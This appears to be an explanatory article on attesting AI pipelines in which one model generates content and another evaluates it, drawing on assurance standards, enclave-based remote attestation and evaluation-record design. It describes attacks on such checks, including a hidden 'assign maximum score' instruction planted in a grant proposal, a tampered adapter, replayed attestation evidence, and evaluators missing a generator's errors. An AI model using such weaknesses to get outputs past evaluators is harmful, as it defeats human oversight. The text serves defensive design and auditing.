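# Attesting a pipeline in which one AI model generates content and another evaluates it

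## What attestation is, and how one model comes to check another

Attestation is the practice of backing a claim with evidence that someone other than the claimant can check. Accountants and computer-security engineers use the word in different senses, and both are relevant to a common design for AI systems in which one model produces something and another judges it. The first model, the generator, writes an answer, a program or a report. The second, the evaluator, reads it and returns a verdict, which may be an acceptance, a rejection or a score. Ordinary code, called the gate, then releases or withholds the output according to the verdict. Together, these three parts form a pipeline. An attestation of the pipeline is a signed statement, backed by evidence, that a third party can check without taking the operator's word for it. Whoever acts on that statement is the relying party.

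### Where one model checks another

Operators use a model as the checker largely because other checks are slow or unavailable. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that software is an exception among the things AI agents produce, because a program can test it and errors surface quickly. Legal work has no such test and needs a qualified practitioner to check it. A service that issues thousands of answers a day can rarely afford to pay a practitioner to check each one.

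Models also review code. The generator writes a change to a program, the evaluator checks the change for faults, and the gate merges it into the main copy or sends it back. Automatic tests usually run as well, but a test catches only the kind of fault its writer had in mind. The evaluator may notice other faults, such as a missing permission check.

In answer moderation, the evaluator checks a chatbot's answers before they reach the reader, and developers often call it a guardrail. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, an open-source tool that picks out the factual claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence on each. Both made errors in testing. Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe texts in its test set. Loki flagged 81% of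 the non-factual items in another set, but it also flagged about 39% of the factual ones.

A third use is scoring applications. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a public funding agency whose model reads each proposal and returns scores on several criteria, written justifications and notes on where its assessment is uncertain. If an applicant used a model to write the proposal, the generator and the evaluator belong to different parties with different interests. In Bicakci's design, a panel of people makes the final decision in place of the gate. The agency has a reason to keep its model and scoring guide secret, since applicants who knew them could tailor their proposals to score well. Applicants have an equally good reason to want proof that the agency used the guide it announced.

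### A company that answers questions about medicines

A hypothetical company answers the public's questions about medicines, such as whether a person can take two drugs together or what to do after missing a dose. Its generator drafts each answer, and 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. The evaluator reads the question and the draft, then accepts or rejects the draft. The gate sends accepted drafts to the person who asked and holds back the rest.

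Before launch, the company tested the evaluator by itself on answers that pharmacists had already marked as right or wrong. The evaluator accepted every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Its false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts, was therefore 10%. The share of the generator's drafts that are wrong is also 10%, but this is a coincidence. The company has now measured each model separately but has not measured the two together.

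### Attestation by an accountant

Suppose the company publishes its false-accept rate and wants outsiders to believe it. Accountants have a procedure for such cases. The international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Such work typically involves three parties, according to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales. The responsible party, here the company, answers for the thing under examination. The users read the result. The practitioner, who must be independent, gathers evidence and writes a report for the users.

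Under the standard, an "attestation engagement" is one in which someone other than the practitioner does the measuring. The company runs the test and states the result, and the practitioner concludes whether the statement is free from material misstatement. If the practitioner ran the test instead, it would be a direct engagement. Both kinds require criteria, the benchmarks for the measurement. The medicines company's criteria would have to establish what makes an answer wrong, for instance whether an accurate answer that omits a warning counts as an error. With a looser criterion, the same evaluator would have a lower false-accept rate.

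The practitioner also has to judge the evidence by its quantity ("sufficiency" in the standard) and its quality ("appropriateness"). An evaluator that accepts 2 wrong answers out of 20 and one that accepts 200 out of 2,000 both have a measured rate of 10%, but the larger test is far better evidence. Quality depends partly on whether the test questions resemble those the public sends in.

How much a reader can rely on the report depends on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the claim. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. United States standards call the corresponding services an examination and a review. They also include agreed-upon procedures,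 in which the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without an opinion. American accountants class that service as attestation, but the IAASB does not count it as assurance. A relying party told that an accountant has "attested" something therefore still needs to ask which service the accountant performed.

Attestation has spread beyond company accounts. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 obtained outside assurance over at least part of it. The US Auditing Standards Board has proposed revised attestation standards that would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029.

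Attestation is newer for AI systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype procedure that includes interviews for each party involved and a template for the final report. A third party carries out the procedure to prevent conflicts of interest. The accountancy firm EY is developing attestation services that cover an AI system from development to retirement, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, to offer an assurance certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

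### Attestation by a machine

An accountant's report on the evaluator's test cannot show which software handled a particular question. The company could keep a signed log of every answer, but the software that gives the answers would also write the log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes about its own flight. The crew may keep the logbook honestly and carefully, but its credibility still depends on them. A flight recorder is more credible because a manufacturer sealed it and an independent investigator opens it.

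Remote attestation gives a computer something like the sealed recorder. The standard description is *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. One machine, the attester, produces evidence about its own state. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. The verifier inspects facts about a computer and never reads an answer about medicines, so it is separate from the pipeline's evaluator.

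The procedure uses two technologies. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies a file without revealing its contents. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the operating system and the cloud company's control software cannot read it. The hardware also holds a secret signing key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.

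If the medicines company put its evaluator and gate in an enclave, an attestation would run as follows.

1. Loading. The company starts the enclave with a program that contains the evaluator, the evaluator's instructions and the gate's code.
2. Measurement. Before the program runs, the platform computes a hash of the code and configuration. This hash is the measurement, *m*. (An accountant's measurement is an assessment against criteria; a machine's is only a fingerprint.)
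3. Nonce. The relying party, or a verifier acting for it, sends an unpredictable number, *n*, that it has never used before.
4. Signature. The hardware signs a document that contains *m* and *n*. The document can also carry a hash of the data in hand, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the input and *r* the output. In symbols, the evidence is Sign(*m*, *n*, *d*).
5. Comparison. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that *n* is the number it sent, and that *m* equals a reference value, the hash of the software it expects. If the document includes *d*, the verifier recomputes that hash from the input and output it holds.

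Each check detects a different kind of attack. Sokolov tried several attacks on a software emulation of a security chip. When he altered the entry representing the model's measurement, the signature stayed valid but the comparison with the reference value failed. When he replayed an old signed statement in response to a new nonce, the nonce check failed. A forged record of the outcome also failed, because the signature covered the hash of the original. Since the chip was emulated and a hash stood in for the model, the experiment demonstrates the logic of the checks but doesn't measure how well real hardware resists attack.

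A nonce proves less about time than it may seem to. It shows that the machine signed the document after the nonce existed, but the measurement inside may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues add up two intervals and require the total to stay under a limit:

(time of appraisal − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < limit

Suppose the enclave measured the evaluator at startup three days ago, and the exchange of messages takes two seconds. The signature is at most two seconds old, but the measurement is three days old and would fail a one-day limit. The measurement's age comes from the attester's own clock, so the verifier must also decide whether to trust that clock. Signed timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but many enclaves have no clock and would have to get the time from the untrusted machine they run on.

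The relying party also needs a source for the reference value. If the program is open source, the relying party can build it and compute the hash itself. If the company keeps its evaluator secret, the relying party needs a hash from someone who has examined that evaluator. A practitioner who reports on a test can provide this by stating the hash of the model tested, which connects the two senses of attestation. The measurement must also cover the model file. Sokolov notes that not every deployment measures that file, and a measurement of the surrounding program alone would stay the same if the company changed the evaluator.

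Remote attestation shifts the need for trust to the hardware manufacturer. Anyone who extracts the signing key, or corrupts the factory process that installs it, can forge evidence. Even when it works, according to Bicakci, attestation certifies only that the declared model and scoring guide processed the unmodified input and that nobody altered the output afterwards. It does not certify that the model made a good decision. The enclave can identify the medicines company's evaluator, but measuring the evaluator's false-accept rate still requires a test.

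A signed statement describes one machine at one time. To keep a history, an operator can enter its statements in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries and makes any change or deletion of old ones detectable. The usual construction hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash, which the operator publishes. Altering any old entry changes the root. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about twenty hashes. If the medicines company logged the reference value of every evaluator it deployed, outsiders could see when it changed models. By comparing roots, they could also catch it showing different histories to different people. They could not detect a deployment that the company never logged.

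### Who relies on the answers

A medicines regulator would care how many wrong answers reach the public across the whole service, and how serious they are. It would also want to know that the system running today is the one the company described in its filing. After an injury, it would need records that the company could not have rewritten since. A regulator with technical staff could take evidence from the company's machines and forward it to a verifier it chooses. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model.

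The customer might be a pharmacy chain that puts the service on its website. It first wants to know whether the evaluator saw the answer on the screen and accepted it. The chain also wants to know how often accepted answers are wrong, because its pharmacists must deal with the consequences. It may not want to inspect hashes. Under what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the company would send its evidence to a verifier once and show the signed result to every customer, as a traveller shows the same passport at many borders.

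To price the errors, an insurer has to estimate how many wrong answers will reach users in a year, what each may cost, and whether they will occur singly or in batches, since one recurring mistake about a common drug could produce hundreds of claims at once. In a comment to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC argued that for high-risk deployments an assurance conclusion should identify the system assessed, its operating envelope, and the evidence and tests behind the conclusion. The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which the conclusion holds. For the medicines company, it might cover questions in English from adults about licensed drugs, and an insurer would want to know how many of the questions the company receives fall outside it.

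## What a claim about the whole pipeline asserts

The medicines company can get an attestation of each of its models. A practitioner reports the generator's 10% error rate and the evaluator's 10% false-accept rate, each with the hash of the model tested, and enclaves prove that these two models are the ones running. Together, these attestations still don't amount to an attestation of the pipeline. The company can multiply the two rates to conclude that 1% of all drafts reach the public as wrong answers only if the evaluator accepts 10% of the wrong drafts this generator produces.

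A pipeline claim is about what the generator, evaluator and gate do together, such as "about 1.1% of the answers this service releases are wrong". The two certificates do not support such a claim, because neither practitioner's report covers the gate or one model's effect on the other.

### The missing premises

Four further facts have to hold before the claim follows, and each can fail while both certificates remain true.

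The evaluator must have judged the exact text that the public receives. Suppose a formatting program shortens accepted answers to fit a phone screen and cuts the sentence "Do not take this with warfarin." The reader then gets a dangerous answer that the evaluator never judged. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives a similar example from payments. A policy gateway approves a transfer to a merchant identified by an alias. An adapter, a program further along, replaces the alias with an account number, and an attacker who controls the adapter substitutes their own account. The adapter signs the result, and its valid signature proves which program produced the final instruction, but not that the account belongs to the merchant the gateway approved.

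The evaluator's verdict must also have determined whether each draft was released. If the gate releases any draft that takes the evaluator longer than five seconds, the evaluator's accuracy is irrelevant to those drafts, which will be most common when the service is busiest. The company must also have recorded every attempt, because a log of only the accepted drafts would not show how many times the generator tried again after a rejection.

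Finally, the evaluator's measured accuracy must hold for the errors that this generator makes. The wrong answers in the pharmacists' test set may have come from students or an older model, and the 10% measures how the evaluator handled those answers.

This last premise needs a different kind of evidence from the others. Hashes, signatures and a measurement of the gate's code can help establish which text the evaluator read, what the gate did with the verdict and how many attempts there were. But only testing can show whether accuracy on one set of errors carries over to another.

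### Two error rates from the same certificates

Let *e* be the share of the generator's drafts that are wrong, and *f* the share of those wrong drafts that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts every correct draft, the share of released answers that are wrong is

*e* × *f* / (*e* × *f* + 1 − *e*)

With both *e* and *f* at 10%, this is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. Out of 1,000 drafts, the gate releases 900 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. If the evaluator instead accepts 40% of this generator's wrong drafts, perhaps because the two models make some of the same mistakes, the result is 0.04/0.94, or 4.3%, and the gate releases 40 wrong answers along with the 900 correct ones.

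Both component certificates stay the same. The generator still gets 10% of its drafts wrong, and the evaluator would still accept 10% of the wrong answers in the pharmacists' test set if the practitioner ran it on that set again.

The evaluator can have both false-accept rates at once because each is an average across kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose it accepts 5% of answers that give a wrong dose and 55% of answers that rely on outdated guidance. If 90% of the wrong answers in the test set give a wrong dose and 10% rely on outdated guidance, its rate on that set is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. The generator may make a different mix of errors. If 30% of its wrong answers give a wrong dose and 70% rely on outdated guidance, the evaluator's rate on them is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 55% = 40%.

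The certificates are also consistent with figures well beyond these two. The share of released answers that are wrong could range from zero, if the evaluator caught all of the generator's errors, to 10%, if it caught none and so made no difference. Without evidence about how the evaluator handles this generator's errors, 10% is the lowest ceiling the company can honestly state.

Multiplying the two rates assumes independence, meaning that the evaluator is no more likely to miss the generator's errors than the errors in its test set. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI systems, contains a theorem with a similar condition. It separately bounds errors from adapting a model to a task and errors in grounding the model's answers in source documents. The bounds multiply, to (1 − ε_adapt) × (1 − ε_ground), only on the assumption that the two kinds of error are independent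 given the training data. Without that assumption, the thesis uses a union bound, which adds the two error rates to limit the chance that at least one thing goes wrong. That is little use to the medicines company, which needs to know how often two things go wrong on the same draft.

### A failure that component checks missed

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a working system whose output deteriorated while every component passed its checks. The system answered questions by retrieving documents and giving them to a language model. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59 over 11 days before anyone noticed.

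The fault lay between the retriever and the model. This kind of retriever represents each document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for documents whose embeddings resemble the question's. Rebuilding the index changed how the system scaled the embeddings, which shifted the similarity scores. As a result, many irrelevant documents entered the model's input, and the model wrote confident but wrong answers based on them. The dashboards showed no problem because the retriever was still returning documents and the model was still returning text.

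This incident is weaker evidence against component certificates than it may appear. The kind of dashboard that Paul and Nandy criticise tracks response times and error rates, which are much cruder than a test of accuracy. A regular test of whether the retriever returned relevant documents might have caught the fault within a day. The system also had no evaluator. However, the medicines company could have a similar failure even with accuracy tests. Suppose an update to the generator leaves its error rate at 10% but shifts the errors from mostly wrong doses to mostly outdated guidance. A monthly retest of each model would show no change, while the share of wrong answers among those released could rise from 1.1% to 4.3%.

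Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents from open-source projects and anonymised companies. They attribute the largest share of silent deterioration to failures of meaning between components. No single remedy they compared shortened the average time to repair by more than 40%, but three or more together shortened it by 71% when they included checks both within and between components.

### Combining proofs about the parts

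Cryptography offers a way to merge attestations of several components into one. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, define a function *A* that takes a set of components, such as a model's weights, its software libraries and the state of its hardware, and returns a single proof. A verifier can check this proof against the set. For two groups of components, *S*₁ and *S*₂, the proofs combine as follows:

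*A*(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) = *A*(*S*₁) ⊕ *A*(*S*₂)

The symbol ⊕ stands for a cryptographic operation that varies with the design. One design sorts the components' hashes and combines them into a single root, as in a transparency log. When one component changes, the others do not need to be attested again. If the medicines company replaced its evaluator, it would only need to attest the new one and update the combined proof.

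Such a proof establishes that the listed components are the expected ones and are unaltered, but not how they are connected. Sun and Evans require the proof to be the same whatever the order of the components, so two models give the same proof regardless of which one writes and which one judges, unless their measured configurations assign the roles. Sun and Evans also require that a valid proof for a large system imply a valid proof for any smaller system it grew from. This requirement supports inferences from the whole to its parts, while the company argues from the parts to the whole.

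The company could record the connections in a file and add it to the set of components. The proof would then cover the file, but a relying party would still need evidence that the running system follows it.

A further difficulty is that the company may have to run its models on a chain of machines in different places, for instance because another developer hosts the generator and will not hand over its weights. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of enclaves for AI agents, note that current attestation is mainly bilateral, in that one verifier checks one enclave. Suppose a pharmacy chain verifies the gate's enclave, and the gate has verified the evaluator's. Whether the pharmacy chain may trust the evaluator depends on what the gate checked, how long ago it checked, and whether anyone gave it authority to vouch for other machines. According to Forough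 and colleagues, nobody has yet proposed a complete calculus for chains of machines, meaning a set of rules for working out what a user may conclude. It would have to cover the integrity of each machine, the origin of each result, the age of the evidence and the withdrawal of trust.

Even a complete calculus of that kind would cover only which software ran and where its inputs came from. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a proposal for governing the identities of AI agents and other software, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe a problem about behaviour, which they call the "composition problem". They imagine an agent whose tools, or "skills", each carry their own attestation. The agent might combine harmless skills into a harmful one, for example by using one skill to read customer records and another to email them outside the company. This combination gains a dangerous ability, whereas the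 one in the medicines pipeline loses some of its protection, but in both cases the examiners approved the parts and nobody examined the combination. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest reserving attestation for the integrity of each skill and scoring the risk of combinations separately, though they present skill-level attestation as speculative.

A measurement is more informative for some components than for others. When code is fixed and deterministic, identifying the code also identifies its behaviour. The medicines company's gate is code of this kind, so anyone with its source and its hash can work out when it will release an answer. The evaluator is a language model, whose behaviour emerges only when it runs, so it needs a test as well as a hash.

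### Auditing the parts, the whole and the connections

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that testing only the finished service also leaves something out. They want auditors to examine the "cascade", or how each component's effect feeds into the next. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier then labels the situation a mental health crisis, and a language model responds accordingly. The employee's passing stress leads to a formal report. An auditor might have approved every component after testing each alone, or seen the bad result in a test of the whole chatbot without being able to explain it.

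How much the explanation matters depends on the relying party. An end-to-end test of the medicines service might find that 4.3% of released answers are wrong, which would satisfy a pharmacy chain that wants only the rate. The company could not tell from that figure whether to replace the evaluator, retrain the generator or repair the formatting program. If different firms supplied these components, an insurer could not tell which one should pay. Neumann and Singh support their case with a review of existing audits and hypothetical examples, but do not estimate how many failures come from cascades.

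Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, reach a similar view about a pair of programs. They propose an "Inspector" that checks an AI system for breaches of AI regulation and a "Mechanic" that repairs them. They would test each program separately and then both together. The pair could enter an endless loop in which the Inspector keeps rejecting the Mechanic's repairs, or an immature Inspector could approve inadequate repairs. Marino and Lane would therefore have a more reliable Inspector, or human experts, judge the final result.

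### How accountants report on subcontracted work

Accountants have long had to decide how to treat work that a company they examine has subcontracted. *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022) contains the text of the international standard, ISAE 3402, which covers reports on firms whose services affect their customers' accounts, such as payroll processors. If a payroll processor rents its computers from another company, which the standard calls a subservice organization, it can choose between two methods of reporting.

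Under the inclusive method, the processor describes the subcontractor's relevant controls along with its own, and the auditor examines both. Under the carve-out method, the processor describes what the subcontractor does but leaves out its controls. The auditor does not examine those controls, but does examine how the processor monitors the subcontractor, which may consist of reviewing an assurance report about it. The auditor must state which method the processor used and, for a carve-out, that the examination did not extend to the subcontractor.

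The inclusive method gives the reader more information but is harder to arrange. It is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it. If the processor cannot get the auditor access to the subcontractor, it may have good reason to switch to a carve-out partway through. The processor is not allowed to drop a control objective to avoid likely criticism from the auditor.

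In the United States, accountants make the same distinction in System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which many technology companies give to their customers. Management at Windsor Group AG (2026) asserted that the company's controls had operated effectively from February 20 to May 20, 2026, *if* the controls it assumed at its subcontractors and customers had also operated effectively. AI evaluators are also subject to such reports. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, identifies Amazon Web Services as the subservice organization that hosts its systems.

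ISAE 3402 applies only to services that bear on financial reporting, but the medicines company could borrow its approach to scope. Suppose the company rents its evaluator from another developer. In a carve-out report, the company could claim that if the evaluator accepts no more than 10% of this generator's wrong drafts, 1.1% of released answers are wrong. The practitioner would state that nobody tested the condition. In an inclusive report, the practitioner would also examine the evaluator, and could remove the condition after testing it on the generator's errors.

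If the company wrote the condition as "provided that the evaluator performs as its developer has certified", it would hold even when 4.3% of released answers were wrong, because the evaluator would still be accepting 10% of the wrong answers in the developer's test set. Two clean carve-out reports, one on the company and one on the evaluator's developer, would also leave a gap, though a customer might assume that together they cover everything. The company's report would exclude the evaluator and the developer's would exclude its customers' generators, so neither would cover the evaluator's accuracy on this generator's errors.

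### When checks of the parts are enough

Checking components separately still has advantages. EURO MILS, a project that studied security evaluation in avionics, reports that the effort of evaluating a system as a single piece grows exponentially with its complexity. Component tests can also be reused, so twenty generators and twenty evaluators need only 40 tests instead of the 400 needed to test every pair.

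Security evaluators reuse certificates for this reason, within limits. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating product security, allows a product to run on another that already has a certificate, but warns that the existing certificate gives no formal assurance about how the two interact or about weaknesses that the combination introduces. For combined products it offers special packages, in which evaluators look for such weaknesses and test the interface between the components. Because the evaluators have limited design information, they consider only attackers of fairly modest ability, so the combination may end up with less assurance than either component had alone. JIL's *Composite product evaluation and certification*, guidance for evaluators, says this approach turned out to be unsuitable and sets out a different method that includes evaluating the integrated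 product.

Defenders of modular checks can reply that such troubles come from incomplete descriptions of the interface. In software engineering, an assume-guarantee contract lists what a component needs from its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the contract for a refund agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If every assumption in a system matches a guarantee from some other component, engineers can derive a guarantee for the whole system without testing it as a whole. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for AI agents that act through tools. The theorem requires that each effect on the combined system break down into effects that the components'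 contracts allow. If the system also isolates the agent, the guarantees hold whatever the agent computes or requests.

Zheng and Yang built such contracts for the controls around an agent. Each contract states the control's assumptions and guarantees, the fields it must preserve, and the changes it may make if it supplies evidence for them. In the payment example, a trusted directory must certify that the account number belongs to the alias. Zheng and Yang ran 2,560 simulated attacks against the full system, and none caused a harmful effect. The strongest of the incomplete versions they compared failed in 65.6% of the attacks. They devised the attacks themselves and describe the results as tests of conformance to their design, so the figures do not predict how real attackers would fare.

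The medicines company could use similar contracts to establish three of its missing premises. The evaluator would sign a hash of the draft with its verdict, the gate would release only text that matched an accepted hash, and the log would have to contain every attempt. Accuracy is another matter, and Zheng and Yang explicitly leave the accuracy of a model's prose outside what they try to prove. A contract that included it might begin like this:

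| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Questions in English from adults about licensed drugs | At most 10% of drafts are wrong |
| Evaluator | The full question and draft; the same mix of errors as in the pharmacists' test set | Accepts at most 10% of wrong drafts |
| Gate | A signed verdict that contains the draft's hash | Releases only accepted drafts, unchanged |

Writing out the contract shows that the evaluator's guarantee depends on the mix of errors, while the generator's guarantee covers only their number. To fix this, the generator's certificate could add that 30% of its errors are wrong doses and 70% rely on outdated guidance, and the evaluator's could give a false-accept rate of 5% for wrong doses and 55% for outdated guidance. Anyone could then calculate the 40% overall false-accept rate, and the 4.3% of released answers that are wrong, without running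 the two models together, so the defenders of modular checks are right to that extent.

The repaired contract still depends on two assumptions. The list of error types must be complete, and the evaluator must miss errors of each type equally often whichever model made them. The 55% was measured on other people's answers or another model's. This generator might present outdated guidance more persuasively, or might have learned it from the same web pages as the evaluator. The company can find out by testing the pair, which means showing the evaluator this generator's errors. It already has most of the material. If its practitioner established the generator's 10% error rate by having pharmacists mark 1,000 drafts, about 100 were wrong, and the company can run the evaluator on those.

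## What the record of the evaluation step must contain

The company could measure the pair's false-accept rate by running the evaluator on the generator's hundred or so wrong drafts. That rate applies to a live answer only if the same evaluator judged it with the same instructions, and the evidence for this is whatever the company recorded at the time. Suppose a patient is injured after following an answer about warfarin, and the company produces a log entry with the question, the answer, a date and the word "accepted". No one can tell from that entry which model judged the answer, what text the model read or what its instructions were.

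This entry would satisfy a reviewer who checks only that the company keeps a log. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 synthetic cases to measure how often such checks go wrong. Each case contains records of a decision by an AI agent, and the test is whether they are sufficient to establish facts such as who acted, under what authority and on what basis. A rule that treated any trace (a step-by-step log of what the software did) as sufficient overstated what the records established in 75% of the cases. A rule that looked for a ledger did so in 50%. Solozobov's own method, which assesses each fact separately, never overstated what the records established, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%. The percentages depend on how Solozobov chose to damage the records, so they are not estimates for real systems.

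### Fields and the substitutions they expose

One way to derive the fields is to list each part of the evaluation that the company or an intruder could swap without changing the rest of the entry.

| Field | Substitution it exposes |
|---|---|
| Hash of the draft | A different answer from the one the evaluator accepted |
| Hash of the full input the evaluator received | A shortened or reworded question or draft |
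| Hash of the model file | A cheaper or older evaluator |
| Hash of the prompt | Instructions to be lenient |
| Hash of the rubric | A looser definition of a wrong answer |
| Sampling settings | Settings that differ from those in the test |
| Tools, with each request and result | An outdated source of drug information |
| Raw verdict | An edited verdict |
| Parsing rule | A rule that reads doubtful verdicts as acceptances |
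| Time, with a nonce or outside timestamp | An old verdict reused, or a new one backdated |

The first two fields overlap, since the evaluator's input contains the draft, but different people can check them. A pharmacy chain that holds the answer can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash, but it cannot recompute the hash of the full input because that input also contains the company's secret prompt and rubric. An auditor with access to the prompt and rubric has to confirm that the input contained the complete draft.

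The name of the requested model is weak evidence of which model ran. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment with 900 sessions in which models reviewed documents and code for errors. Song recorded the model that each session requested but not an identifier for the one the provider served. Song also had no record of the prompts that some of the reviewers received. One script had survived only in a later version, so Song had to infer the prompt for two of the ten experimental conditions.

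Instructions can also differ from their label. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) mention a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded, with no warning. A record of the package's name and version would have been accurate but misleading, so they ask that the record include the configuration in force when the program ran.

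The record must contain the evaluator's sampling settings, because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random. One of these settings, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran one compressed model on the same multiple-choice benchmark on three computer set-ups, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. They attribute the spread to random sampling, although they fixed the seed, a number that is supposed to make the random choices repeatable. An auditor can use the recorded settings to check whether the company ran the evaluator as it did in the test. But the record must also contain the original verdict, because running the evaluator again with the same settings may produce a different one.

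The record should contain the evaluator's verdict as written, because the gate acts only on the yes or no that a parsing rule extracts from it. A rule that searches for the word "accept" would release a draft on the verdict "I cannot accept this answer." Suppose the evaluator rejects 90 of the 100 wrong drafts, but the rule misreads five of those rejections as acceptances. The gate then releases 15 wrong answers instead of 10, and the share of released answers that are wrong rises from 1.1% to 1.6%. If the company kept only the parsed results, all 15 would appear in the log as ordinary acceptances.

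The record must also state the rule for handling missing and unreadable replies. In one run by Schnabl and colleagues, the model's accuracy was six percentage points higher when they left out the answers that their program could not parse. Song found 14 review sessions that had timed out, crashed or returned unreadable output. The original scoring had counted each one as a review that found no errors, so a gate that released content whenever the reviewer raised no objections would have released it in all 14 cases.

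A single signature must cover all the fields. If the company signed them separately, it could pair a genuine acceptance of one draft with the hash of another. Someone must also keep the original texts, because a hash can't be checked without the text it was made from. A hash may not conceal a short text such as a patient's question. Anyone could hash the few thousand most likely questions about medicines and look for a match, so the company should add a secret random value, called a salt, before hashing and disclose it only to people entitled to check. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that stronger evidence requires keeping more records for longer, which may conflict with data-protection law. They suggest making only the records that an opinion rests on tamper-evident, rather than records of everything the system does.

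### A record for each grant application

Bicakci's design for a funding agency includes most of these fields. For each proposal, the agency's system produces an "attested evaluation bundle", which an applicant's representative or an appeal board can check later. Bicakci did not build the system or measure its overhead.

The evaluator cannot safely read a proposal as submitted, because an applicant might hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page. A cleaning program first removes hidden text, comments and metadata, keeping the visible words and section structure. It hashes the original file (H_orig) and then the cleaned text (H_can). It also writes a report on anything suspicious, so the agency keeps evidence of any attempted manipulation.

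The cleaned text then enters the enclave, which checks it against H_can, joins it to the system prompt and the rubric, and hashes the combined text (H_I). The model evaluates the proposal, and the enclave hashes the output (H_O). Finally, the enclave signs a packet with these contents:

- the four hashes
- the measurement of the model, rubric, prompt and software
- the hardware's attestation report
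- a timestamp from an outside authority
- the output itself, with its scores and justifications

The signing key exists only for that session, and the attestation report certifies that the key came from the measured program.

The two input hashes are useful for different complaints. An applicant who suspects that the agency evaluated the wrong file can hash their own copy and compare it with H_orig. That comparison can't show whether the cleaning program dropped a table of results, because H_orig would match either way. An auditor would have to run the cleaning program on the original file and compare the result's hash with H_can.

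This step matters because the cleaning program runs outside the enclave. The enclave can prove that the model received the text whose hash is H_can, but it never receives the original file and has to take H_orig from the agency's log. Bicakci's five checks for a verifier include comparing H_orig with the submitted file, but not re-running the cleaning program. Bicakci does note elsewhere that an auditor can check whether the cleaning followed the agency's policy.

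The agency publishes a reference manifest containing the approved hashes of the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. It signs the manifest when it adopts the policy and enters it in a transparency log, so if it changed the rubric in March, it could not claim in June that the new rubric had applied to January's proposals. But the agency still decides what the manifest contains, which Bicakci regards as a conflict of interest. An independent body such as a regulator would be a better custodian.

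The manifest does not list the sampling settings, although they might fall under the "security-critical configuration" that the enclave measures. Bicakci intends the report on suspicious content to be part of the bundle, but the formula for the signed packet omits it, so the agency could alter that report without invalidating the signature.

None of this shows that a score was fair. According to Bicakci, the bundle can pass every check even if the model is badly calibrated, the rubric favours a certain style of proposal, or the training data left the model biased towards certain institutions. Finding those faults takes model audits, bias analyses and human reviewers. The bundle is still useful to a rejected applicant, who no longer has to wonder whether the agency used a different rubric or edited the scores. The applicant can concentrate on whether the rubric was fair.

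### One attestation for a whole test

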